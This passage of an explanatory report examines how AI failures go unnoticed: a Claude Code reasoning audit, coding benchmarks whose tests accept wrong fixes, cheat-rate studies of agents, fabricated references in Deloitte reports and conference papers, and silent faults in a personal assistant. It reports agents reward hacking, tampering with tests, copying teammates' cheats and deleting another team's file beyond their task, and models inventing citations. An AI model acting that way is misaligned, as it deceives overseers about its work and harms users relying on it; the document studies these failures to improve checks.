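The audit attributes this to shorter reasoning. Claude Code began hiding the text of Claude's reasoning in March, so Vanik estimated its length from a signature attached to each block. In 7,146 samples with both text and signature, their lengths had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the median block had already shrunk by 67% in late February. Vanik suspected that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to server load and hiding the text to conceal the rationing.

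Cherny replied that hiding the text changed only the display, not how much Claude thought. He named two changes that could have shortened the reasoning. On 9 February, Anthropic switched the default to "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to think, and in early March it lowered the effort setting. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain a decline in February, but Anthropic's April account does not list it among the three causes.

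It remains unclear whether adaptive thinking was responsible. Vanik said the problem persisted with adaptive thinking off and effort set to maximum. In replies to a later comment by bcherny, one user said a suggested setting had made a huge difference, while another said they still got poor results.

The dates only partly support InfoQ's statement that the audit's symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes. The number of files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes. The smaller decline in March is consistent with the lower effort setting. The audit's data end six days after the reasoning bug began and two weeks before the length limit was introduced.

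The audit also has weaknesses. The good period contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the two later periods. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during the good period, so the audit may partly compare two models. Vanik also ran more sessions at once in March (five to ten or more) than in February (one to three).

Some of the audit's most striking figures are its least reliable. Vanik wrote a program to catch Claude giving up too early, and it triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he wrote it in response to that behaviour, so the earlier zero is weak evidence of a change. The audit also reports an 80-fold increase in requests from February to March, but its February data contain only 1,498 requests for 5,608 user prompts. Since each prompt needs at least one request, many February records are probably missing.

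Even so, the audit suggests that Anthropic could usefully track interruptions, or files read per edit, across many users. It could do this without knowing the right answer to any task, and perhaps without engineers reading conversations. These measures would need careful interpretation because they also change when people take on different work.

AMD kept using Claude after the episode. In July, according to Fortune (2026), AMD said it would embed Claude across its software development and engineering teams as part of a partnership in which Anthropic will also use AMD's chips.

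### What the earlier remedies covered

After the server faults of 2025, Anthropic promised remedies such as continuous evaluations in production. These may have helped in 2026, when the company could immediately confirm that its servers and developer interface were working. But an evaluation that calls the model directly supplies its own effort setting, conversation history and system prompt, so it does not test the parts of Claude Code that had changed.

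A more sensitive evaluation might have caught the problem with the length limit, but it would not necessarily have prevented the lower effort setting, since Anthropic already knew about the resulting loss in performance. User reports were more useful. Anthropic says that feedback sent through Claude Code and reproducible examples posted online enabled it to find and fix the problems.

The new remedies deal more directly with the harness. Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to restrict instructions written for one model to that model. Changes that could reduce intelligence will go out gradually, after a "soak period" in which the company watches for problems. These steps would probably have exposed the length limit sooner. They might not have applied to the reasoning bug, because Anthropic had intended the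 change that caused it as an efficiency improvement, and none of the measures specifically tests resumed sessions.

InfoQ reported in May that a Reddit user had found brevity instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the length limit. The user quoted "short and concise" rather than the numerical limits, so this may have been a separate instruction. Other users complained that Claude Code was passing some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. They could see this only in detailed logs. One warned that in automated work the resulting errors go unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream".

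By October, Claude was writing roughly 90% of Claude Code's code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The team said nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program, and described one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. More rounds may not catch a bug like the erased reasoning, which Opus 4.7 found when it had access to code from the other repositories.

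## Code from AI agents that passes its tests and is wrong

Unit tests and code reviews failed to catch the bug that made Claude Code forgetful, and programmers rely on the same checks when an AI agent writes code for them. Researchers can study these checks at scale because agents' fixes for hundreds of public programming tasks are available, along with the tests those fixes passed.

### A wrong fix that passes two tests

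A unit test checks a program on one chosen input and gives no direct information about any other.

Suppose a calendar program has a function that gives the number of days in February, and the function always returns 28. A user complains that 29 February 2024 is missing. The project has two tests: one expects 28 days for 2023 and already passes, and the other expects 29 days for 2024 and fails. An agent submits this fix:

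```python
def days_in_february(year):
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
```

The new function returns 29 whenever the year is divisible by 4, so both tests pass. But a year that ends a century is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so February 2100 will have 28 days and the function returns 29. The function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so most users would never see the error. A third test, for 2100, would have shown that the fix was wrong.

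### How SWE-bench scores a fix

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of real projects. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators looked for changes that developers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that came with tests. They confirmed that the tests failed on the old code and passed with the developers' fix. A model gets the old code and the issue report, but not the tests that its fix has to pass.

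The full SWE-bench benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, is a set of 500 of these tasks that software developers checked by hand. The reviewers looked for tasks on which a good fix could fail because the issue report was vague or the tests were too strict, so their review did little to remove tests that let wrong fixes pass.

Such tests are unsurprising, because developers wrote them to confirm that their own fixes worked. An agent may solve the problem differently and make a mistake that the developer had no reason to test for.

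### Stronger tests on accepted fixes

Two groups retested accepted fixes in 2025. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write additional tests for each task. They ran these on the agents' fixes and the developers' fix, and two of the researchers examined the cases where the results differed. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Of the 584 accepted fixes that agents had produced for those tasks, 92 (16%) were wrong.

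In one task from seaborn, a library for drawing charts, a function that fits a curve to two columns of paired numbers had to handle missing values. The project's test removed values from both columns, and one agent's fix passed it. When Yu and colleagues removed a value from only one column, the fix stopped with an error because it deleted the gaps from each column separately, leaving columns of different lengths. If each column had lacked one value in a different row, the lengths would have matched, and the function would apparently have paired the wrong numbers without warning.

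The software that read the test results was also faulty. When the record of a test ran over two lines, the software could record a comment as the test's name, so some tests were not counted properly. After correcting this as well, Yu and colleagues had found, in total, 169 wrong fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified and 176 that had passed SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the same benchmark. The corrections changed the ranks of about a quarter of the entries on the Verified leaderboard.

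*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined fixes by three leading agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the accepted fixes failed.

The researchers then used a language model to look for inputs on which an agent's fix and the developers' fix behaved differently, and found some for 29.6% of the accepted fixes. A difference is not always an error, because an issue report may allow several behaviours. The researchers inspected 77 of these differing fixes by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong. From this, they estimated that about 11% of all accepted fixes were wrong, and that these had raised the agents' scores by roughly 6 percentage points. The true share may be higher, because they counted only the clear cases.

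In one case, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly rejected a point's ordinary coordinates as imaginary numbers, but only when a setting called "evaluate" was off. The developers had repaired the check for imaginary numbers, whereas the agent's fix skipped it whenever the setting was off. The agent's fix removed the error and passed the tests, but the library would now accept coordinates that really were imaginary.

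### What maintainers would merge

The maintainers who decide what goes into a project's code may still reject a change that passes every reasonable test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 fixes by AI models as if they were real contributions, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each fix. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests.

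That figure allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark's scores.

METR's "roughly half" and Wang and colleagues' 11% measure different things. Some of the fixes that the maintainers rejected did not solve the problem or broke other code, but others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The models also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually respond to comments and try again. METR's figure is therefore better evidence about how much work remains after the tests pass than about how often the code is wrong. The newest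 model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

### An agent that scores by doing nothing

Checks that inspect a task's result directly can also fail, including the database comparison that exposed false claims of success in Advani's study. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in how τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, uses this comparison. Some of τ-bench's airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that gives empty replies also leaves it unchanged, and passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

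The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks for agents. In seven, a wrong result could pass or a right one could fail. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill, or could not solve even with it. The researchers also corrected CVE-Bench, a security benchmark.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| **τ-bench, airline tasks** | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible tasks | Up to 38 points too high |
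| **KernelBench** | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| **CVE-Bench** | One check counts an attack that was attempted but had no effect | 32.5 points too high |
| **SWE-Lancer** | The tests are not properly isolated from the agent | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
| **OSWorld, browser tasks** | Websites have changed since its release | 28 points too low |

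Some of these flaws are easy to find by running an agent that does nothing. If it scores well above zero, something is wrong with the tasks or the scoring. OSWorld, by contrast, may have worked well when it was new, but it depended on live websites, and 13 of its 46 browser tasks stopped working as the sites changed.

### Tests that reject correct code

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision mainly to many tests rejecting correct code and to models having seen the answers in training, rather than to weak tests.

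OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imported a function called "get_annotation". That name was not in the issue report, so a working fix that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things that were not in the report. One SymPy task described a single problem with a function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three problems.

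The 138 tasks were not a random sample. The flawed ones make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the tasks that OpenAI did not audit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks had errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Looking at tasks that a model fails works well for finding tests that are too strict but poorly for finding tests that are too lenient, because a model tends to pass those.

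Overly strict tests also cause a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose 10% of the tasks in a benchmark reject correct fixes. A model that writes correct fixes for 40 tasks in 100 will fail 64, but only 4 of those failures will be due to the tests. A model that writes correct fixes for 90 will fail 19, and 9 of those will be due to the tests. An unchanged benchmark that was good enough for one year's models can therefore be misleading for the next year's.

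Training on the answers causes a different error. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the developers' fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't demand, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. The code in such a case may be correct, but the score is a misleading measure of how well the model would do on a problem it had never seen.

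### Models that aim at the test

In all of these cases, the model may have been trying to do the task. In reward hacking, by contrast, a model cheats to pass an automated check. The leap-year fix above is an ordinary mistake that the tests were too weak to catch. A model that was reward hacking might instead write a function that returns 29 for 2024 and 28 for every other year, just to pass the same two tests.

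The two problems need different remedies. An extra test for 2100 catches the ordinary mistake. A model that is trying only to pass the tests can adapt to each new one it sees, so the operator also needs tests that the model can neither see nor change. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model intends to deceive, and warns that such behaviour could mislead users when success is hard to verify.

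Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate that *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

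Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes overstepping a boundary, so these percentages do not measure how much accepted code is wrong. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The results do show that how far an operator can trust a passed test can depend greatly on the choice of model.

An agent's instructions and its teammates' work also affect whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents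 may therefore copy a bad submission even after a check has caught it.

Little is known about how often this happens in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about misbehaving agents. An automated classifier labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 1.2% as tampering with tests, while 43.4% concerned agents that did more than they should have. The collection probably understates the problem, because people can complain only about what they notice and a successful cheat looks like finished work.

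### What tests catch

Tests stop most wrong fixes. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that the three agents' fixes passed on about 58 tasks in 100, and about 6 of those fixes were wrong. If the other 42 attempts were all wrong, the tests caught 42 of 48 wrong fixes, or about seven in eight. The real proportion is somewhat lower, because some rejected fixes were probably correct.

METR's study also suggests that the tests' rejections are usually correct. Its five models made 475 attempts at 95 tasks, and the tests rejected 210. Maintainers looked at 31 of the rejected fixes, which covered 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one of those issues. This is consistent with OpenAI's audit because the samples differed. METR's included failures by weaker models from 2024, and most of those failures were real, while OpenAI chose tasks that a stronger model had repeatedly failed.

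Human review is also an imperfect standard. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human fixes that their projects had already merged. A reliable test gives the same result every time it runs on the same code, and a developer can run thousands of tests after every change. The sensible response is to improve tests and keep reviewers for what tests can't measure.

Better tests need not take much money or work. Running all of a project's existing tests would have exposed 7.8% of the accepted fixes in Wang and colleagues' study as wrong. Yu and colleagues spent an average of $1.60 per task on generating tests, or about $800 for SWE-bench Verified, plus computing time and their own review. Zhu and colleagues used a checklist to reduce CVE-Bench's overstatement of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, and security experts confirmed the improvement.

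Both methods for strengthening SWE-bench compare an agent's fix with one that the developers have already written, so they can't be used on a new problem. Outside a benchmark, someone has to decide what the right behaviour is before writing the test. If the agent that wrote the code also writes the tests, both may contain the same wrong assumption, as in Wu's example of the misplaced files.

### How long flawed test sets stayed in use

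OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*) and abandoned it on 23 February 2026, a little over 18 months later. Wang and colleagues published their evidence of wrong fixes in March 2025, about seven months after the release, and Yu and colleagues followed in June. Developers therefore kept using Verified as a standard measure of progress for 11 months after outsiders had shown that it accepted wrong code.

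OpenAI doesn't say when it first suspected a problem, but it says that progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that this raised the question of whether the models or the tasks were at fault. A plateau like this can reveal tests that are too strict, but tests that are too lenient push scores up, which gives developers less reason to look for a problem.

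OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Most of the attention went to strict tests and vague instructions, but reviewers also found tests that would accept an incomplete fix. Human engineers chose this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and a process led by AI agents did so in 4.1%.

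OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro had lasted less than five months, and outsiders had objected to it much sooner. The LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared the day after OpenAI made the recommendation. A contributor to the discussion reported auditing the whole benchmark and finding that 15% to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable. The contributor had told the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped the benchmark before OpenAI did, because some models were copying solutions instead of working them out.

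Still, OpenAI found the flaws faster the second time. It had already learned from its audit of Verified what to look for, and it says newer models make flaws in a benchmark much easier to find.

### How long defects survive after merging

Once a project merges an agent's code, any errors the tests missed go into real use. Several studies follow such code over time, but most track lines of code rather than defects.

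In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines of code that people and agents had added to 215 open-source projects. They compared the groups with a hazard ratio, the rate at which developers modify agents' lines at any given time divided by the rate for human lines. A ratio above 1 means agents' code gets modified sooner. The researchers repeated the analysis in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count lines or whole contributions.

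Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, the result depended on the statistical method. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, people modified Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. When they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together, this was true in only 3 of the 22, no more than chance would produce.

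Rahman and colleagues also discuss a study by Xia and Miller that comes closer to measuring defects. In 182 projects, Xia and Miller found that agents' lines of code lasted about as long as human lines, but that developers changed them to fix defects at 1.49 times the rate for human lines. Agents' code may therefore contain more errors. However, the result depends on how researchers decide which changes were fixes. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, their result changed with the way they classified the changes.

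How long a line of code survives is weak evidence of its quality. Developers may leave it alone because it is right or because nobody has discovered that it is wrong. The leap-year function, for example, could survive until 2100.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined about 302,600 changes that AI assistants made in more than 6,000 GitHub projects. They used static analysis, which checks code without running it, to compare the code before and after each change. They found 484,366 new problems, and 22.7% of those they tracked were still present in the latest version of the project.

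That figure is easy to misread because 89.3% of the problems were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it wrong. The figure also doesn't measure how long problems lasted, because some of the changes were more than two years old and others very recent. Some problems may have disappeared only because someone deleted the code for another reason. Static analysis recognises only certain patterns, so it would find nothing wrong with the leap-year function.

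The study includes one defect with a known lifetime. In librealsense, a software library from Intel, GitHub Copilot replaced a number in a performance-testing script with a named constant but never defined the constant. The script failed with an error whenever it reached that line, but the defect stayed in the project for more than three weeks before a maintainer fixed it. Users would find it much harder to notice a function that returns a wrong number without an error.

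## Invented references that passed human review

Automated tests can check code, but mostly people have to check reports and research papers. Language models sometimes cite books, articles or court rulings that do not exist, and researchers call these hallucinated references. Anyone can detect one in a few minutes by looking it up, yet they have got past a large consultancy and the expert reviewers of leading AI conferences.

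### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the Targeted Compliance Framework, which uses an IT system to automate penalties such as pausing a jobseeker's benefits. On 23 December 2024, after the system had failed several times to follow the law, the department hired the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review it. According to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025), the review focused on whether the system's rules could be traced back to law and policy. This made accurate legal references more important than in most consultants' reports.

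Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025, and DEWR published it on 14 August. Emails that DEWR (2025) released under freedom of information law show its errors. Seven footnotes cited two books that Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor, never wrote. Another footnote cited a nonexistent article by Carolyn Adams in a real law journal. The report also quoted two sentences by "Justice Davis" from *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on the government's "robo-debt" scheme. The judge's name is Davies, and the quotation does not appear in her orders, which do not contain the cited paragraphs, 25 and 26. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) also reports two references to a nonexistent work by Björn Regnell, a Swedish professor.

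### What the reviewers checked

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. Near the end of the project, staff had given generative AI their source list and draft citations and asked it to complete the citations in the required style. They had also asked it to shorten a summary of the Amato case. Staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

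The chief executive gave a less favourable account in an apology on 14 October, saying that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)). Both accounts could be true if staff read the text but skipped the comparison with the sources that they had been trained to make. It is therefore unclear how much Deloitte checked the references.

The department's check is better documented. On 1 July, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. The footnote numbers in the list match those in the final report, so the draft probably already cited the invented works. But the footnotes citing them contained no links, so a check for broken links could not expose them.

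### From the first question to the refund

On 22 August, eight days after publication, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked about four of the sources. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed the errors, and Crawford had confirmed that the books attributed to her did not exist.

Deloitte initially played down the problem. In a statement drafted that day, it said that the content of each article was accurate and that a few titles "did not fully match the corresponding sources". It also sent DEWR replacement references. It offered two sources to replace the Adams article, one of them a real paper by Adams about the structure of the Information Commissioner's office. Deloitte seems to have looked for sources to fit a sentence it had already written.

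The journalist asked about the Amato quotation on 27 August. DEWR also went through the footnotes one by one, and its checker could not find at least a dozen of the works cited, far more than the journalist had asked about. Some of those works may exist, and the checker may have missed them. The checker also flagged a wrong report number in three footnotes but accepted the same wrong number in two others.

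On 8 September, the department wrote to Deloitte demanding the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11. In the letter, which DEWR (2025) also released, the department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors. Deloitte sent corrected documents on 26 September, and DEWR published the new report on 3 October. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, Finance officials told a Senate hearing on 8 October that Deloitte had made the refund, about 22% of the contract. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the page that hosts the report, records further corrections on 3 February 2026.

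The silent period lasted 49 days from the date of the final report, but the public could read the report for only the last eight. The first public repair came six weeks later.

Deloitte and the department say that the findings and recommendations did not change. Rudge told Tadros and Karp that nobody could trust the recommendations, because AI had done the core analysis. The letters show that Deloitte used a DEWR-approved AI tool to analyse the system's code, and separately used AI in later publishing tasks, which produced the invented references. The bad references are therefore weak evidence that the code analysis was wrong, but a good reason to check it. Deloitte says the note on AI that it added to the corrected report covers only the approved tool, so readers would not learn from it how the errors arose.

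A second Deloitte report, a 526-page study of health care staffing for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, went uncorrected for longer (Fortune, 2025). It drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from academic papers that did not exist. The province released the report in May 2025, and a local news outlet, the Independent, exposed the false citations about six months later.

### Why an invented reference looks right

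A language model writes by predicting likely text, and references follow strict patterns. If an entry is incomplete, the model can fill the gap with a probable title, publisher and year. Crawford published *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution* with Federation Press in 2017. An invented book with the same author and publisher, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion*, is therefore a likely continuation, and it looks plausible to a reviewer who knows her work for much the same reasons. Because a model can produce a well-formed, plausible reference without a real source, neither quality is good evidence that the source exists.

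Confirming that a source exists is much quicker than checking that it supports the claim. Suppose a reviewer needs 2 minutes to confirm that a source exists and 20 minutes to find the relevant passage and compare it with the text. DEWR's check covered 141 footnotes in the final report. With one source per footnote, a reviewer working at these hypothetical speeds would need under 5 hours to confirm that the sources exist and 47 hours to check that they support the text.

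Deloitte's reference to an article by Terry Carney shows why the second task is harder. The article exists, but the report gave it the wrong title. The journalist said in the enquiry that Deloitte had used the article to justify a modular computer system, when the article argued against excessively restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic", because a modular system could allow more human judgement. To decide who is right, someone has to read both documents and understand the subject.

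### Accepted papers at AI conferences

Scientific peer reviewers have missed the same kind of error. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The software flagged references it could not find on the web or in academic databases, and GPTZero's staff then checked each one by hand. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report at least 100 invented citations. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), these appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned, and three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

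The conference was in December, and Fortune (2026) reported the finding on 21 January, so these references had stood for at least several weeks.

Reviewers could have caught many of the invented references with spot checks. Suppose a paper has 50 references, two of them invented, and each of four reviewers looks up five at random. One reviewer has a 19% chance of finding an invented reference, and the four together have a 57% chance. GPTZero's count includes only accepted papers, so it can't show how often reviewers catch invented references.

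In *Phantom References*, outside researchers Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used an automatic tool called RefChecker and found at least two likely invented references in about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025 and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. This is several times GPTZero's rate, even though GPTZero also counted papers with only one. Part of the gap may exist because Russinovich and colleagues also counted references with substantially wrong author lists. RefChecker's errors may also explain some of it, since the figure is for "likely" cases.

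Invented references have also passed review in other fields of computing. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained an invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. Most date from 2025, but those from 2024 had been public for more than a year before the study appeared. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. The researchers checked 464 suspicious references from several venues by hand and confirmed only 30 as invented.

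### Court filings

Lawyers have submitted invented cases to courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, heard in New York in 2023, a brief cited rulings that ChatGPT had made up. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers said they could not find the rulings. Unlike most peer reviewers and clients, opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up the authorities the other side cites. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. It can include only filings that someone caught, so it does not show how many invented authorities courts have accepted.

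### Mistakes that people make

People also cite badly. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) audited 50 survey papers on language models. Of the 9,012 references that could be checked, 41 (0.45%) gave a faulty identifier for a real work and 13 (0.14%) were invented. Deloitte's report also contained ordinary errors, such as two authors with their first names swapped. AI tools may have introduced some of these faulty details too, so neither example shows human error alone.

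But invented references are a newer problem. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed them only in the most recent part of its data, and Russinovich and colleagues found increases at several conferences after the release of ChatGPT. If careless authors had always produced them at this rate, they would be equally common in older papers. The harm is also different, because a reader can usually find a source despite a wrong year but has no evidence to examine if the source is invented. A real source that contradicts the claim it is cited for may be worse than either, but none of these counts measures how often that happens.

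### What automatic checks catch and miss

Software can now look up references very cheaply. Russinovich and colleagues spent about $0.04 per paper in one large scan. At that price, checking all the papers GPTZero scanned would cost less than $200. The greater burden is the time people spend dealing with false alarms.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested automatic checkers on 2,526 references, more than half of them invented or altered. In published papers, the rate is usually below 1%. The table applies the test results to 10,000 references, 100 of them invented.

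| Checker | Invented references caught, of 100 | Real references flagged, of 9,900 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lookup of digital identifiers only** | 22 | 426 | 5% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 48 | 495 | 9% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 91 | 1,525 | 6% |
| **GPT-5.1 with database searches** | 97 | 4,732 | 2% |
| **Database program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 99 | 366 | 21% |

Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more false references but also led to more false alarms, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. The last method did best by sending only uncertain cases to a language model. Kim and colleagues developed that method's database program alongside the test, so they treat its result as an upper limit. Even at that limit, about four in five flags would be wrong, and a person would have to review them all. ICLR, another AI conference, used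 an automatic checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with references confirmed to be invented, but reported a significant rate of false alarms.

An automatic audit can also be badly wrong. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in the 50 survey papers could not be traced. The software had read them from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text made valid identifiers look false. It had also extracted no citations from 16 papers. A reader's question led İlter to repeat the audit using the authors' source files, and the corrected version appeared in November. Of the 13 references that were actually invented, none was among the 939 citations that the first audit had flagged, and nine were in papers that it had failed to read.

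Most of those 13 combined details from real publications. One gave the correct identifier for a well-known paper, Self-Refine, but with invented authors and an altered title. A program that checks only whether an identifier works would accept it. İlter's automatic comparison of authors' names, which should help with such cases, flagged only two of the nine mixed references. Someone found the other seven by reading the entries.

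None of these programs checks whether a source supports the claim. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports that RefChecker found no errors in its 26 reference entries, and that all 19 warnings turned out to be harmless differences, such as a preprint that had since appeared in a journal. The paper cautions that this audit does not show that every source supports the claims near it. A good checker would probably have flagged the wrong title that Deloitte gave Carney's article. Once Deloitte corrected the title, the same checker would have accepted the reference, whether or not the article supported the claim.

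## Twenty-two unnoticed failures in one AI assistant

Wei Wu's June 2026 study describes 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June in which something went wrong in a personal AI assistant that Wu runs, while the system appeared healthy. These failures were smaller than the ones OpenAI, Anthropic and Deloitte explained after complaints from users or other outsiders, and no outsider could have seen them.

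About 40 scheduled jobs look for new research papers, summarise them, analyse Wu's notes overnight and send the results as messages. By the end of the study, Wu had 4,286 unit tests and 827 checks that compare the running system with written rules. Wu gives examples in *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (2026) and earlier posts on the same blog. One rule limits the assistant to 12 tools, and its check counts the tools that reach the model. Before that check existed, the assistant spent weeks sending 18 tools with every request.

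When the early incidents happened, the assistant had far fewer checks than it eventually did. According to Wu's posts, it had 692 unit tests and 36 further checks on 9 April, and Wu had built the first of those 36 only two days earlier.

Wu sorts the incidents into five classes.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment quirks** | Software passes its tests on one machine and fails on the machine that runs it | A program that watches the other jobs stopped, and stayed off for seven days |
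| **Wrong assumptions** | One program relies on something about another that isn't always true | A model left out a line of its answer, so every later field shifted by one place and a separator appeared as a message's title |
| **Lost errors** | Software reports an error, but nobody receives it in a usable form | For two days an alert gave only "502: Bad Gateway", because three programs in turn had dropped details of the cause |
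| **Fabrication** | A model turns the result of an earlier fault into plausible text | A routine digest analysed a crisis that had not happened |
| **Missed steps and blind diagnostics** | Someone forgets an operational step, or a diagnostic tool can't see the fault | A finished and tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The last class is the largest, with eight incidents. Wu's May post appears to describe the job in the table. The job missed two nightly runs, and the user noticed after 48 hours.

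### How an error message became a report of a crisis

Every night, a job sends about 290 notes to a language model, which picks out interesting findings. A second round of model calls then looks for themes across those findings. One night, the job went wrong in the following steps:

1. Text that the assistant had copied from the web contained half of a two-part character code, which is not valid on its own.
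2. The program preparing a request to the model stopped when it reached this character, so it sent an incomplete request.
3. The adapter, which passes requests to model providers, rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. A script printed the message to its standard output, the channel from which the next program reads results. Scripts have a separate channel for errors, but this one didn't use it.
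5. The next program stored the error messages as findings from the notes.
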